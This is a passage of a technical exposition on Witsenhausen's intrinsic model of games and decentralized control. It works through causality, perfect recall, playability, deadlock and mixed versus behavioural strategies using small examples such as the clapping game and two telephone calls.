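The sets H_(a) and H_(a,b) then both equal "heads", since Bob always follows when Alice starts. Likewise, H_(b) and H_(b,a) both equal "tails".

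So far φ may be any map. It could let Alice go first exactly when Bob is going to play L, which nobody could arrange if Bob chose after her. It could also have an agent act before another agent whose action he observes. A further condition has to exclude both cases.

### Witsenhausen's causality condition

Take a list κ, and write z for its last agent and E for the set of agents before him. A model is causal if some configuration-ordering φ satisfies, for every list κ,

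H_κ ∩ G ∈ F ⊗ 𝒰_E for every event G in I_z,

where 𝒰_E is the field of events about the actions of the agents in E. If κ contains only z, then E is empty and the right-hand side is F. In words, wherever the order of play begins with κ, whatever z can tell apart depends only on Nature and on the actions of those who went before him.

Every field contains the whole space H, so G may be H, and the condition then requires H_κ itself to belong to F ⊗ 𝒰_E. Nature and the earlier actions must therefore determine whose turn it is, which rules out the order that depends on Bob's future choice. Simpson and Yüksel (2022) base much of their analysis in *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* on this requirement, which was a lemma in Witsenhausen's 1971 paper.

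Checking the coin example only requires intersecting H_κ with the atoms of z's field, because every other event in that field is a union of atoms. The table leaves out empty intersections, which belong to every field.

| List κ | H_κ | Field to check | Intersections with its atoms | What they may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | heads | Alice's | heads | the coin |
| (a, b) | heads | Bob's | heads and top; heads and bottom | the coin and Alice's action |
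| (b) | tails | Bob's | tails | the coin |
| (b, a) | tails | Alice's | tails and left; tails and right | the coin and Bob's action |

Every intersection meets its condition, so the model is causal. In the first row, Alice's field contains events about Bob's action, but they lie entirely within tails, so their intersection with heads is empty.

No other configuration-ordering works. By the condition with G = H, the set H_(a) must be an event about the coin alone. It cannot include tails, because Alice would then know "tails and left" before Bob had acted. By the same argument, H_(b) cannot include heads. One of them must move first, so Alice starts on heads and Bob on tails. Other models allow more than one ordering. When Alice and Bob act simultaneously, with trivial fields, the constant orders (a, b) and (b, a) are both causal. Causality requires only that at least one suitable ordering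 exists, and it ensures that the model is playable.

The example contradicts the previous slide's remark that a causal model must have at least one agent whose information depends only on Nature. Neither Alice nor Bob is such an agent, since each sees the other's action for one outcome of the coin toss. The remark is true if the same agent moves first in every state of Nature. In general, causality guarantees only that some agent can move first in each state, and that agent may vary with the state.

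The confusion may come from changes in the definition. According to Simpson and Yüksel, the order in Witsenhausen's 1971 paper could depend on the agents' actions but not on Nature, so the same agent always had to move first. By that definition, the coin example would not be causal. Witsenhausen's 1975 paper slightly generalised the condition, and current versions let φ depend on the whole configuration.

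*Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) compares Witsenhausen's model with the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the arrows between variables never form a cycle. These diagrams fix the causal order in advance, while Witsenhausen's model does not.

### When both chance and an action set the order

Simpson and Yüksel construct an example with three agents, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. A coin s is also 0 or 1. If s = 1, the order is 2, 1, 3. If s = 0, agent 1 starts and his action determines the rest: the order is 1, 3, 2 if he chooses 1, and 1, 2, 3 if he chooses 0. Before acting, each agent sees a reading of 0, ½ or 1, which may also depend on further chance variables n, m₁ and m₃ with values 0 or 1:

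- Agent 1 reads 1 if s = n = 0, reads 0 if s = m₁ = u₂ = 1, and otherwise reads ½.
- Agent 2 reads 1 if s = n = 1, reads 0 if s = 0 and u₁u₃ = 0, and otherwise reads ½.
- Agent 3 reads 1 if m₃ = u₁ = 1, reads 0 if u₁ = u₂ = 0, and otherwise reads ½.

The model is causal even though agent 2's reading involves agent 3's action and vice versa, because the agents can always act in an order where each reading depends only on chance and actions already taken. If s = 0, agent 1 acts first. If he chooses 0, the product u₁u₃ is 0 whatever agent 3 does, so agent 2 can act next. If he chooses 1, then u₁ = u₂ = 0 is impossible, so agent 3's reading no longer depends on agent 2 and agent 3 can act next. If s = 1, agent 2's reading depends only on n, so he can act first. Agent 1's reading then involves only chance and u₂, so he can act second, and agent 3 acts last.

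Simpson and Yüksel also show how to turn a causal model into a sequential one by introducing an imaginary agent for each turn. In the coin example, the first agent is Alice on heads and Bob on tails, and the second is the other person. The first agent knows how the coin landed, the second also knows the first one's action, and the two always act in the same order. This lets them apply methods for sequential control problems to non-sequential ones.

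One drawback of the translation is that the agent for the first turn has the action set {T, B, L, R}, although the coin always rules out two of the four. An imaginary agent is also sometimes Alice and sometimes Bob. This does not matter for Simpson and Yüksel, who study teams with a common objective, but in a game between rivals the agent would belong to different players depending on the coin. The translation also has difficulty when Alice cannot tell whether she is acting first or second. She then has to do the same thing in both turns, and separate fields for two imaginary agents cannot express that restriction.

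### The general definition of perfect recall

Now let Alice and Bob be two agents of one player, for example a doctor who treats two patients. Alice decides on the treatment of one patient and Bob on that of the other, and the coin determines which patient arrives first. If the doctor never forgets anything, a definition of perfect recall should apply to her. The inclusions for a fixed order do not hold here, because neither agent's field contains the other's. The event "tails and left" belongs only to Alice's field, and "heads and top" only to Bob's.

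The general definition in the 2022 paper by Heymann and colleagues starts from the choice field of each agent,

C_a = 𝒰_a ∨ I_a,

which, as before, covers what he knew and did. For a set E of agents, C_E is the join of their choice fields. If E is empty, C_E is the trivial field {∅, H}.

Consider a player with finitely many agents, and let φ order only her own agents, leaving out everybody else's. As before, κ is a list of her agents, z is its last agent, and E is the set of those before him. She has perfect recall if some φ satisfies, for every list κ,

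H_κ ∩ G ∈ I_z for every event G in C_E.

So wherever her agents act in the order κ, the last of them knows everything that the earlier ones knew and did. This condition has the same form as causality with the fields swapped, because it specifies what z must know rather than limiting what he may know. If φ is constant, H_κ is the whole space if κ begins the fixed order and empty otherwise, and the definition reduces to the inclusions for one person over several periods.

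In the coin example, Alice's choice field has six atoms. On heads she knows only her own action, which gives "heads and top" and "heads and bottom", with two configurations each. On tails she knows both actions, so each of the four configurations is an atom by itself. Bob's choice field has the atoms "tails and left" and "tails and right", and the four configurations with heads separately. The lists of two agents require the following:

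- For κ = (a, b), intersecting Alice's choice field with heads leaves the atoms "heads and top" and "heads and bottom". Both are atoms of Bob's field.
- For κ = (b, a), intersecting Bob's choice field with tails leaves "tails and left" and "tails and right". Both are atoms of Alice's field.

For κ = (a) and κ = (b), the definition requires only that Alice's field contain "heads" and Bob's contain "tails". Both conditions hold, so the player has perfect recall. Bob cannot recognise the event "tails and left" when he acts, but perfect recall does not require him to, because Alice learns it only after he has acted.

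Simpson and Yüksel similarly adjust the older term "classical". They call a model classical if, in every possible order, each agent has all the information of the agents before him. The coin example meets this definition but not Witsenhausen's original one, which required a single order for all configurations.

The definition does not require φ to be causal, but in a playable model the earlier argument from absence of self-information still shows that none of the player's agents knows anything about the actions of her later agents. The argument needs only one new step, because the order may continue from κ to a later agent b in several ways. In each case, b knows what z knew by perfect recall, and combining the cases gives the same contradiction as before. Heymann and colleagues call this property partial causality because it concerns only the player's own agents.

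### Knowing who came before

Perfect recall contains a requirement that is easy to overlook. Taking G = H gives

H_κ ∈ I_z for every list κ that ends in z.

Each agent must therefore know which of the player's other agents have already acted, and in what order. Causality does not require this. Simpson and Yüksel point out that an agent in a causal model need not know who acted before him, or even his own place in the order, as long as "the universe", or an umpire, knows.

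Suppose that Alice no longer sees the coin but hears a bell only if Bob has acted before her and gone left. Her field now has two atoms, "tails and left" and everything else. Bob's field is unchanged. The model is still causal with the same φ, and no other order works. But if Alice hears nothing, either she is first or Bob has already gone right. "Tails" is not an event in her field, so the player lacks perfect recall. Agent 1 in the example with three agents is in a similar position when he reads ½. He may be starting, with s = 0 and n = 1, or following agent 2, with s = 1.

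Kuhn's theorem depends on this requirement. To replace a player's single random plan with separate draws, Heymann and colleagues construct a rule for agent a on each set H_κ with κ ending in a, then combine the rules. Agent a can follow the combined rule only if he can tell which H_κ he is in. The proof therefore uses H_κ ∈ I_a for every such κ, including κ = (a), where he acts first. But according to a footnote to the definition, the condition is void for lists of one agent.

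The footnote causes no problem. For a given agent a, the sets H_κ with κ ending in a are disjoint and cover H, because a has exactly one place in the order of each configuration. If his field contains all those sets in which somebody precedes him, it also contains their union and the complement of that union, which is H_(a). So an agent who always recognises that others have gone before him can also recognise that nobody has. In the coin example, Alice knows when tails has come up and Bob has acted, so she also knows when heads has come up and she is first.

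### An earlier choice decides: two telephone calls

In another example from the slides by Heymann and colleagues, a man wants to marry and has two former partners, q and r. He telephones one of them and proposes. If she refuses, he may telephone the other. He is a player with two agents, p₁ and p₂, and each woman is a player with one agent. Agent p₁ chooses q or r. Agent p₂ chooses q, r or ∂, where ∂ means no second call. Each woman answers Y or N. Nature plays no role, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 configurations. A configuration includes an action for every agent, so it specifies an answer even for a woman he never telephones.

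The man's first agent knows nothing, so his field is trivial. The other fields on the slides do not match the story. Each woman's printed field tells her whether he telephones her, but it also includes the factors 𝒰_q and 𝒰_r, so she sees both women's answers before she gives her own. This violates absence of self-information. In the story, she learns only whether he telephones her, not whether she is his first choice or what the other woman answers. Without these two factors, her field has two atoms.

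The printed field of p₂ also contains both women's answers, although the second woman has not yet answered when he decides whether to telephone her. Correcting the women's fields does not fix this. Suppose that p₁ telephones q and she refuses. Let p₂ telephone r if r's answer is no, and make no call if it is yes. Let r answer yes if p₂ telephones her, and no if he does not. If he telephones her, she answers yes, so by his rule he makes no call. If he does not, she answers no, so by his rule he telephones her. No configuration satisfies both rules, so the model is not playable. Agent p₂ should know only whom p₁ telephoned and what she answered.

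| Agent | Atoms of the corrected field | Configurations in each |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | the whole space | 24 |
| p₂ | q refused; q accepted; r refused; r accepted (in each case, the woman whom p₁ telephoned) | 6 |
| q | he telephones q; he does not | 16 and 8 |
| r | he telephones r; he does not | 16 and 8 |

The earlier choice determines whose answer p₂ hears, so his information field is not a product with one factor for each agent. Writing it as a product means giving him both answers or neither, which may be how the mistake arose.

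Agent q receives a call if the man's two choices are (q, q), (q, r), (q, ∂) or (r, q), and none if they are (r, r) or (r, ∂). If p₁ chooses q, she is on the telephone whatever p₂ does later, so she can answer before p₂ acts. If p₁ chooses r, she has to wait for p₂. The configuration-ordering is therefore

φ(h) = (p₁, q, p₂, r) if p₁ chooses q, and φ(h) = (p₁, r, p₂, q) if p₁ chooses r.

(In the slides, the second list repeats r and omits q.) No fixed order would work, because p₂ would have to come after q to hear her answer to a first call and before q to make her a second call.

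To check causality, let p₁ choose q. The other case is the same with the women exchanged.

- κ = (p₁): his field is trivial, so it depends on nothing.
- κ = (p₁, q): wherever p₁ has chosen q, her field says only that he is telephoning her, which depends on p₁'s choice alone.
- κ = (p₁, q, p₂): his field separates "q refused" from "q accepted", which depends on the actions of p₁ and q.
- κ = (p₁, q, p₂, r): her field separates the configurations in which p₂ chooses r from those in which he chooses q or ∂, which depends on the action of p₂.

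The set H_κ in each of these lines is either the whole space or "p₁ chooses q", so the earlier actions always determine whose turn it is, and the corrected model is causal.

The man also has perfect recall. His agents always act in the order p₁, p₂, even though the women's places vary. Agent p₁ knew nothing, so his choice field describes only whom he telephoned, and p₂'s information field contains this choice field. The man would still have perfect recall if he forgot the woman's answer before deciding on the second call, because the definition requires only that p₂ know what p₁ knew and did, and p₁ acted before she answered.

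Each woman makes only one decision, so she has nothing to remember and automatically satisfies the definition. An earlier version of the theory, in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020), defined perfect recall only for causal games and used lists of all the players' agents. Its proof required each agent to know which agents had acted before him, both his own player's and other players'. In the telephone game, q would have to know whether the man had already tried r. She cannot tell, so she would lack perfect recall even though she has no past decision to forget. The 2022 definition avoids this by ordering only the player's own agents.

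## Agents who wait for each other, and a game that cannot start

An order of play may depend on chance or on earlier choices, but some information fields allow no order. Suppose Alice and Bob meet at a narrow door. Each either goes through (1) or holds back (0), and each sees what the other does before choosing. Nature plays no role, so H has four configurations (u_a, u_b). Alice's atoms are u_b = 0 and u_b = 1, and Bob's are u_a = 0 and u_a = 1. Each has to wait for the other, so neither can choose first.

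### The closed-loop equations

Although neither can act first, their strategies may still determine an outcome. Each has four strategies: always hold back, always go, copy the other, or do the opposite of the other. A configuration is a possible outcome if both actions agree with the strategies, which means that it solves the closed-loop equations

u_a = λ_a(u_b) and u_b = λ_b(u_a).

The table lists the solutions for all sixteen pairs of strategies.

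| | Bob always 0 | Bob always 1 | Bob copies | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice always 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Alice always 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Alice copies | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | none |
| Alice does the opposite | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Twelve pairs each have exactly one solution. If both agents copy, they may both go or both hold back, and their strategies do not determine which. If Alice copies and Bob does the opposite, no outcome is possible, because her action would have to both match his and differ from it. The misprinted fields of the telephone game failed in the same way.

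Teneketzis uses the pair of copying strategies to show why the problem matters to a control theorist. If two outcomes are consistent with the same strategies but have different rewards, the strategies have no definite expected reward, so one cannot look for the best strategies.

### Playability and the solution map

Playability requires the closed-loop equations, u_a = λ_a(ω, u) for every agent a, to have exactly one solution u for every choice of strategies λ and every state of Nature ω, so the model of the door is not playable. In a playable model, the solution map S_λ assigns to each ω the configuration S_λ(ω) = (ω, u), where u is that solution. For example, the strategies given earlier for Alice, Bob and their coin have the solution map S_λ(ω⁺) = (ω⁺, T, L) and S_λ(ω⁻) = (ω⁻, B, R).

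The solution map must also be measurable for outcomes to have probabilities. The probability that the outcome lies in an event G is the probability of the set {ω : S_λ(ω) ∈ G}, so this set must belong to F. According to Teneketzis, every playable model has a measurable solution map if the action sets are countable, or if all the spaces are Souslin spaces, a wide class that covers most cases of interest. It was not known whether this holds in general.

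Because the definition covers all strategies, playability is a property of the information fields. Making a field finer gives its agent more strategies, so it can make a playable game unplayable, but not the reverse. For example, if Bob stops watching Alice, he has only the two constant strategies in the left half of the table, and every pair of strategies there has exactly one solution.

Teneketzis also considers conditions that apply only to particular strategies. An engineer who designs both controllers in a system can avoid the four bad pairs. In a game between rivals, nobody chooses both strategies, so it makes more sense to require playability for every pair.

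### Why no agent can know his own action

Playability implies the model's restriction that no agent's information field may depend on his own action. Witsenhausen stated this without proof, and Heymann and colleagues prove it.

Suppose a model is playable, but some event G in I_a depends on agent a's own action. Then there are two configurations h′ and h″ that differ only in that action, with h′ in G and h″ outside it. Let every other agent always take the action he takes in both configurations. Let agent a take his action from h′ if G occurs, and his action from h″ if it does not. The other agents' maps are strategies because they are constant, and agent a's map is a strategy because it depends only on whether G occurs. But h′ and h″ both solve the closed-loop equations for the same ω, which contradicts playability.

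The same event also produces strategies with no solution. If agent a swaps his two actions, taking the one from h″ when G occurs and the one from h′ otherwise, neither h′ nor h″ is consistent with his strategy, and no other configuration can be.

Therefore, no event G in I_a can depend on agent a's own action u_a, a property called absence of self-information. Each such G is the product of the set of all possible actions of agent a and the slice of G at any fixed value of u_a, which is a measurable set in the remaining coordinates.

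The converse is false. In the door example, neither agent's field contains an event about that agent's own action, yet the model is not playable. Alice's action indirectly affects what she sees, through Bob's action. If Bob copies her and she switches from always holding back to always going, she sees him go rather than hold back.

Playability rules out this indirect influence too. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a playable model, an agent cannot change what he sees by changing his strategy while the others keep theirs. To see why, let G be an event in I_a, and suppose that for some ω such a change by agent a moves the outcome from h in G to h′ outside G. Now let agent a use a third strategy, under which he takes his action from h′ if G occurs and his action from h if it does not. Let h* be the resulting outcome for the same ω.

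- If h* is outside G, agent a takes the same action as in h. Both h* and h are then outcomes when he always takes that action and the others keep their strategies. By playability h* = h, but h is in G.
- If h* is in G, the same argument gives h* = h′, but h′ is outside G.

Either case is a contradiction, so the third strategy has no outcome and the model was not playable after all.

### The clapping game

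A playable model need not have an order of play. Witsenhausen's 1971 paper gives an example with three agents, which Heymann and colleagues present as a game. Alice, Bob and Carol sit at a round table with their eyes closed. Each reaches out one hand to the neighbour on the left or the right. If two hands touch, the third person hears a clap.

Let 1 mean reaching towards the next person in the cycle Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, and let 0 mean reaching towards the previous one. Bob's and Carol's hands touch if he reaches towards her (u_b = 1) and she reaches towards him (u_c = 0). So Alice hears a clap exactly when u_b(1 − u_c) = 1. The three fields are

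- I_a = σ(u_b(1 − u_c)),
- I_b = σ(u_c(1 − u_a)),
- I_c = σ(u_a(1 − u_b)),

where σ(x) denotes the field of events that depend only on the value of x. Each field has two atoms, "clap" with two configurations and "silence" with six. For Alice, "clap" is {(0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0)}.

Each person chooses one action for silence, called the default, and one for a clap, called the response. This gives each person four strategies, so there are 4³ = 64 profiles. We write d_a, d_b, d_c for the defaults and r_a, r_b, r_c for the responses.

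At most one person can hear a clap. If all three actions are equal, everybody reaches the same way round the table and no hands meet. Otherwise, a 1 comes just before a 0 at exactly one place in the cycle. The two people there clap hands, and the third hears them.

If the three defaults agree and everybody takes the default action, nobody hears a clap, so this configuration solves the equations. If the defaults do not agree, exactly one person would hear a clap when everybody takes the default action. Suppose it is Alice, so that d_b = 1 and d_c = 0. She changes her action to r_a. Bob would hear a clap only if Carol chose 1, and Carol would hear one only if Bob chose 0, so both hear nothing whatever Alice does. They keep to their defaults, so (r_a, 1, 0) is a solution. The cases where Bob or Carol hears the clap follow by rotating the three names.

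| Defaults (Alice, Bob, Carol) | Who hears a clap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | nobody | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | nobody | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 0) | Alice | (r_a, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1) | Bob | (0, r_b, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 1) | Carol | (1, 0, r_c) |

There are no other solutions. In any solution where nobody hears a clap, all three agents take their default actions, and these are equal. In any solution where somebody hears a clap, the other two take their default actions, and these are a 1 followed by a 0. The defaults therefore disagree, and they determine who hears the clap. So each of the 64 profiles has exactly one outcome, and the game is playable. The table also shows that whether Alice hears a clap depends only on d_b and d_c, so she cannot affect it.

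The game nevertheless cannot start. The causality condition allows the first player to have information only about Nature. Since Nature plays no role here, the first player would need a trivial field, and none of the three has one, so the model is not causal. A referee given the players' strategies could work out the outcome from the table, but the players could not reach it by acting one after another.

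Some profiles do have an order. Suppose that Alice always chooses 0, whether or not she hears a clap. Carol then cannot hear one, so she can act next, and Bob can act last. If Alice always chooses 1, Bob cannot hear a clap, so he can act before Carol. By rotation, an order exists whenever at least one person ignores the clap, which covers 56 of the 64 profiles. In the other eight, everybody's action depends on the sound, so everybody has to wait. Heymann and colleagues check only these eight. They leave out the profiles with a constant strategy, but their conclusion is correct because those can be solved in order.

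### Causality implies playability

Witsenhausen proved that a causal model is always playable. The proof follows the order of play. Fix the strategies and a state of Nature ω, and let φ be a configuration-ordering that satisfies the causality condition.

1. The sets H_(z), one for each agent z who might go first, are disjoint and cover H. By causality they depend only on Nature, so ω determines the first agent z₁.
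2. Wherever z₁ goes first, his information also depends only on Nature. His strategy therefore selects the same action at every configuration that contains ω, and this gives his action.
3. The sets H_(z₁, z) divide H_(z₁) according to who comes next. They depend only on Nature and on z₁'s action, so the next agent z₂ is now determined. His information depends on the same two things, which gives his action.
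4. Repeat until every agent has acted.

The resulting configuration solves the closed-loop equations, because no agent's action depended on anything chosen later. It is the only solution, because any other would have to agree with it at the first step, then the second, and so on. In a later version of their paper, written with Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel give a short inductive proof along these lines. They also note that the solution map is measurable, since the procedure builds each action from measurable functions.

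In the corrected telephone game, for example, let the man telephone q first, telephone the other woman after a refusal, and make no second call after an acceptance. Let q refuse if he telephones her and r accept. Agent p₁ chooses q, so q acts next and answers N. Agent p₂ hears the refusal and chooses r, who answers Y. (Each woman also needs an answer for the case in which he does not telephone her, but this procedure never uses it.)

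The clapping game shows that the converse of Witsenhausen's theorem is false.

### Deadlock

Andersland and Teneketzis introduced deadlock-freeness to describe what goes wrong in the clapping game. A model is deadlock-free if, for every choice of strategies and every state of Nature, one can order the agents so that no action depends on itself or on the actions that follow. The clapping game is not deadlock-free, because no such order exists in the eight profiles where everybody listens. Teneketzis gives a variant with a binary state of Nature ω, in which people can hear claps only if ω = 1. Anyone can begin if ω = 0, but the same eight profiles deadlock if ω = 1.

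Deadlock is a practical concern in computing and manufacturing. Teneketzis mentions data networks, distributed databases and flexible factories, where circumstances may determine which of two operations has to wait for the other. A fixed order would prevent deadlock, but a system without one can sometimes perform better.

Checking deadlock-freeness directly means considering every strategy profile. Andersland and Teneketzis found an equivalent condition on the fields alone, called causal implementability. It requires a configuration-ordering φ such that, for every configuration h and agent z, each event in I_z contains either all or none of the configurations that agree with h on Nature and on the actions of the agents before z in φ(h). So when agent z acts, later actions cannot change what he sees.

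Causality implies causal implementability, which implies playability. Causality requires Nature and the earlier actions to determine whose turn it is, whereas causal implementability does not restrict φ in this way. Suppose Alice and Bob act simultaneously with trivial fields, and let φ put Alice first exactly when Bob is going to choose L. This φ satisfies causal implementability, because neither agent sees anything, but it does not satisfy causality. The model is still causal, because a constant order satisfies causality.

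If φ satisfies causal implementability in a finite model, we can always build a better order by adding agents one at a time for each ω. At each stage, we add the lowest-numbered remaining agent whose information no longer depends on the actions still to come. There is always such an agent. In any configuration that agrees with ω and the actions so far, the first agent in φ's order for that configuration who has not yet acted qualifies, because everyone earlier in that order has acted and the agent's information is therefore settled. The new order depends only on Nature and earlier actions, so it satisfies the causality condition.

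This argument can fail on infinite spaces because the set of configurations at which the procedure selects a given agent may not be measurable. Andersland and Teneketzis obtained a near-equivalence only under countability conditions, and Teneketzis noted that the general case was open. Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel address the question for standard Borel spaces, which include the real line and most spaces that occur in applications. They prove that for every causally implementable system, one can construct a causal system in which all the original strategies remain available and have the same costs.

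The proof relabels the agents' readings so that no two agents can ever have the same one. An umpire who sees the reading of the kth agent to act can then tell who that agent is. By causal implementability, this reading depends only on Nature and the first k − 1 actions, so the identity of the kth agent does too, which is the property that causality adds.

This step needs causal implementability to hold for the new readings, and relabelling can destroy it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have blank readings, and again Alice goes first exactly when Bob will choose L. Before the relabelling, the first reading is blank no matter who acts first, but afterwards it shows who acts first, which reveals Bob's choice before he has made it. A constant order avoids the problem in this example, and in finite models the construction above always provides a suitable order. For infinite spaces, the proof as written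 covers only orders that remain causally implementable after the relabelling.

### What memory contributes

So far, the order of play has come from conditions on what agents may not know. Memory requires agents to know certain things, but in a playable model it also produces an order. For one person with fixed dates, memory of past information is enough to make a playable model sequential, as shown earlier. If the order can vary, perfect recall takes its place. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a playable model, a player who has perfect recall with some configuration-ordering φ of her own agents also has partial causality with the same φ. As in the definition of perfect recall, let κ be a list of her agents, z its last agent and E the set of those before him. Partial causality requires that for every such κ and every event G in I_z,

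H_κ ∩ G does not depend on the actions of any of her agents outside E.

The event may still depend on Nature and on anything that the other players do.

By the earlier argument, each agent who acts after z knows what z knew, so H_κ ∩ G is an event in his own field and cannot depend on his action. Perfect recall gives H_κ ∈ I_z, and therefore H_κ ∩ G ∈ I_z, so the event does not depend on z's action either.

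Setting G = H shows that H_κ does not depend on those actions either. Nature, the other players and her own earlier actions therefore determine which of her agents acts next. Heymann and colleagues compare this result with Ritzberger's work on trees, in which perfect recall gives past, present and future an unambiguous meaning for the player.

The assumption of playability is necessary. Suppose a person acts on Monday and on Friday, and both her agents have the complete field over H. Friday's agent knows everything that Monday's agent knew and did, so the person satisfies the definition of perfect recall. But Monday's agent also knows what the person will do on Friday.

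If one player controls all the agents, there are no other players' actions to consider, so partial causality is the same as causality. A single player with perfect recall can therefore never face a playable game that cannot start, but several players with perfect recall can. When Alice, Bob and Carol are separate players in the clapping game, each makes only one decision, so each automatically has perfect recall and each player's single agent is trivially in order. The game is playable, but there is no order for the three agents together.

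If any two of the agents belong to the same player, she lacks perfect recall. Suppose that Alice and Bob are her agents. Perfect recall requires both to recognise which of them acts first, but the only events in both their fields are ∅ and H, so the order between them would have to be fixed. Whoever acted second would then have to know which way the first had reached, which is clear from a clap but not from silence.

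## Two partners who cannot see each other's moves

Suppose Alice and Bob are now two agents of one player, like partners in a card game. Alice plays T or B and Bob plays L or R, both face down, so neither sees the other's choice. Nature plays no role, both fields are trivial, and H has four configurations. The partners may agree on anything beforehand but cannot communicate during play. If they want to be unpredictable, it matters whether they draw lots together beforehand or separately during play.

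### Two ways to randomise

A player's pure strategy consists of one strategy λ_a for each of her agents. In a finite game, she has finitely many pure strategies and can randomise in two ways.

- A mixed strategy is a probability distribution μ over her pure strategies. She draws one pure strategy before play, and all her agents follow it.
- A behavioural strategy specifies, for each agent a and each atom G of I_a, a probability distribution β_a(· | G) over his actions. Each agent draws his own action, independently of the others.

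Heymann and colleagues define mixed and behavioural strategies using Aumann's device of giving every agent a random number between 0 and 1. An agent's action may depend on the random numbers of all the player's agents under a mixed strategy, but only on his own under a behavioural strategy.

In a playable game, a configuration h = (ω, u) is the outcome exactly when ω occurs and each agent's strategy selects his action u_a at h. If one player controls all the agents, the probability of h is therefore

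P(ω) · μ(all λ with λ_a(h) = u_a for every agent a)

under a mixed strategy, and

P(ω) · ∏ β_a(u_a | G_a(h))

under a behavioural strategy, where G_a(h) is the atom of I_a that contains h. If there are other players, their strategies contribute one more factor, which is the same in both formulas. Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they always give every configuration the same probability, whatever the probabilities of Nature's states and the strategies of the other players.

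Every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, because the player can make all the draws in advance, one for each agent at each atom, and write down the results as a pure strategy. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, published a proof of this for game trees and credited it to Dalkey. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, note that some games have behavioural strategies with no mixed equivalent. This can happen only if one play can pass through the same information set twice. Kuhn's definition rules this out, and so does the field model, where each agent acts only once.

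An agent can draw either an action for the atom that occurs or a complete strategy for all his atoms. Both methods give the same outcome probabilities, because the probability of h involves only what each agent does at one atom. The 2020 paper by Heymann and colleagues calls the second method "product-mixed" if the agents draw independently of one another.

### Half (T, L), half (B, R)

Alice and Bob toss a fair coin together before the game. On heads they play (T, L), and on tails they play (B, R). This is a mixed strategy. To reproduce it with separate draws, Alice would play T with probability p and Bob would play L with probability q.

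| Outcome | Shared toss | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 1/2 | pq |
| (T, R) | 0 | p(1 − q) |
| (B, L) | 0 | (1 − p)q |
| (B, R) | 1/2 | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

The second row requires p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0, then pq = 0, and if q = 1, then (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0. Either way, an outcome that should have probability 1/2 never happens, so no behavioural strategy is equivalent to the shared toss.

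The table also shows which mixed strategies do have an equivalent. With separate draws,

P(T, L) · P(B, R) = P(T, R) · P(B, L),

because both sides equal p(1 − p)q(1 − q). Conversely, any distribution over the four pairs with this property comes from separate draws. A mixed strategy has three free probabilities here and a behavioural strategy only two, so most mixed strategies have no behavioural equivalent.

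The player does not have perfect recall. If we put Alice first, memory of past information holds, since both fields are trivial and I_a ⊂ I_b. Memory of past actions fails, because Bob's field does not contain 𝒰_a. Putting Bob first gives the same result with the names exchanged. Forgetting her actions did no harm when the player followed a pure plan, but it is enough to make the two kinds of randomisation differ. Bob can work out Alice's action from the result of a shared toss, but not when they draw separately.

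The shared toss fully makes up for Bob not seeing Alice's card, because a mixed strategy lets the player produce any distribution over the four pairs, as she could if he saw it. *Behavior strategies, mixed strategies and perfect recall* (1995) shows that mixed strategies compensate fully for imperfect recall exactly when the player has A-loss recall, meaning that she forgets only her own choices. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* distinguishes two kinds of information beyond the information partition, and mixed strategies carry both while behavioural strategies carry only one.

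### What separate draws cost

To measure the difference, suppose an opponent guesses which matching pair the partners will play, (T, L) or (B, R). The player receives 1 if the partners play the matching pair the opponent did not guess, and 0 otherwise. The opponent is a separate player with a single agent, whose field is also trivial.

The player wins with probability P(B, R) if the opponent guesses (T, L), and with probability P(T, L) if the opponent guesses (B, R). Her guaranteed probability of winning is therefore the smaller of the two, which we call m. Any pure strategy has m = 0, since it plays at most one of the two pairs.

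With a mixed strategy, P(T, L) + P(B, R) ≤ 1, so m ≤ 1/2. The shared toss achieves 1/2.

With separate draws,

m² ≤ P(T, L) · P(B, R) = p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 · 1/4,

because a number times its difference from 1 is never more than 1/4. So m ≤ 1/4. Equality requires p = q = 1/2, and these values do give 1/4. The partners then fail to match half the time, and when they do match, the opponent has guessed the pair half the time.

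In mixed strategies, the game has the value 1/2. The player can guarantee that much, and the opponent can hold her to it by guessing each pair with probability 1/2. In behavioural strategies, the player can guarantee only 1/4, but the opponent still cannot hold her below 1/2, because she could always play the pair that the opponent guesses less often, without randomising.

The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In an equilibrium, the player would win with probability at least 1/2, because otherwise she would switch to the pair that the opponent guesses less often. But the opponent, also playing a best reply, would keep that probability to at most 1/4. If Alice and Bob were two separate players with the same payoff, it would be an equilibrium for everyone to toss a fair coin. Neither partner could then gain by changing strategy alone, because a gain requires both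 to change together.

Thompson gives two reasons for studying behavioural strategies. One is that a "player" may be a team that cannot agree on a common strategy between plays or communicate well enough during play. The other is that a game is often easier to solve in behavioural strategies. Thompson also compares what a player or a coalition can guarantee with each kind of strategy, and notes that the amount is often lower with behavioural strategies.

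But the guaranteed amounts can be equal without perfect recall. If there is no opponent, for example, Alice and Bob lose nothing by drawing separately, whatever the payoffs, because some pure strategy is optimal and a pure strategy needs no draw. Thompson proves that the amounts are equal for all payoffs exactly when the game is equivalent, in terms of what coalitions can guarantee, to one with perfect recall. Requiring the same probabilities for all outcomes is stricter than requiring the same guarantees.

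### A forgotten coin

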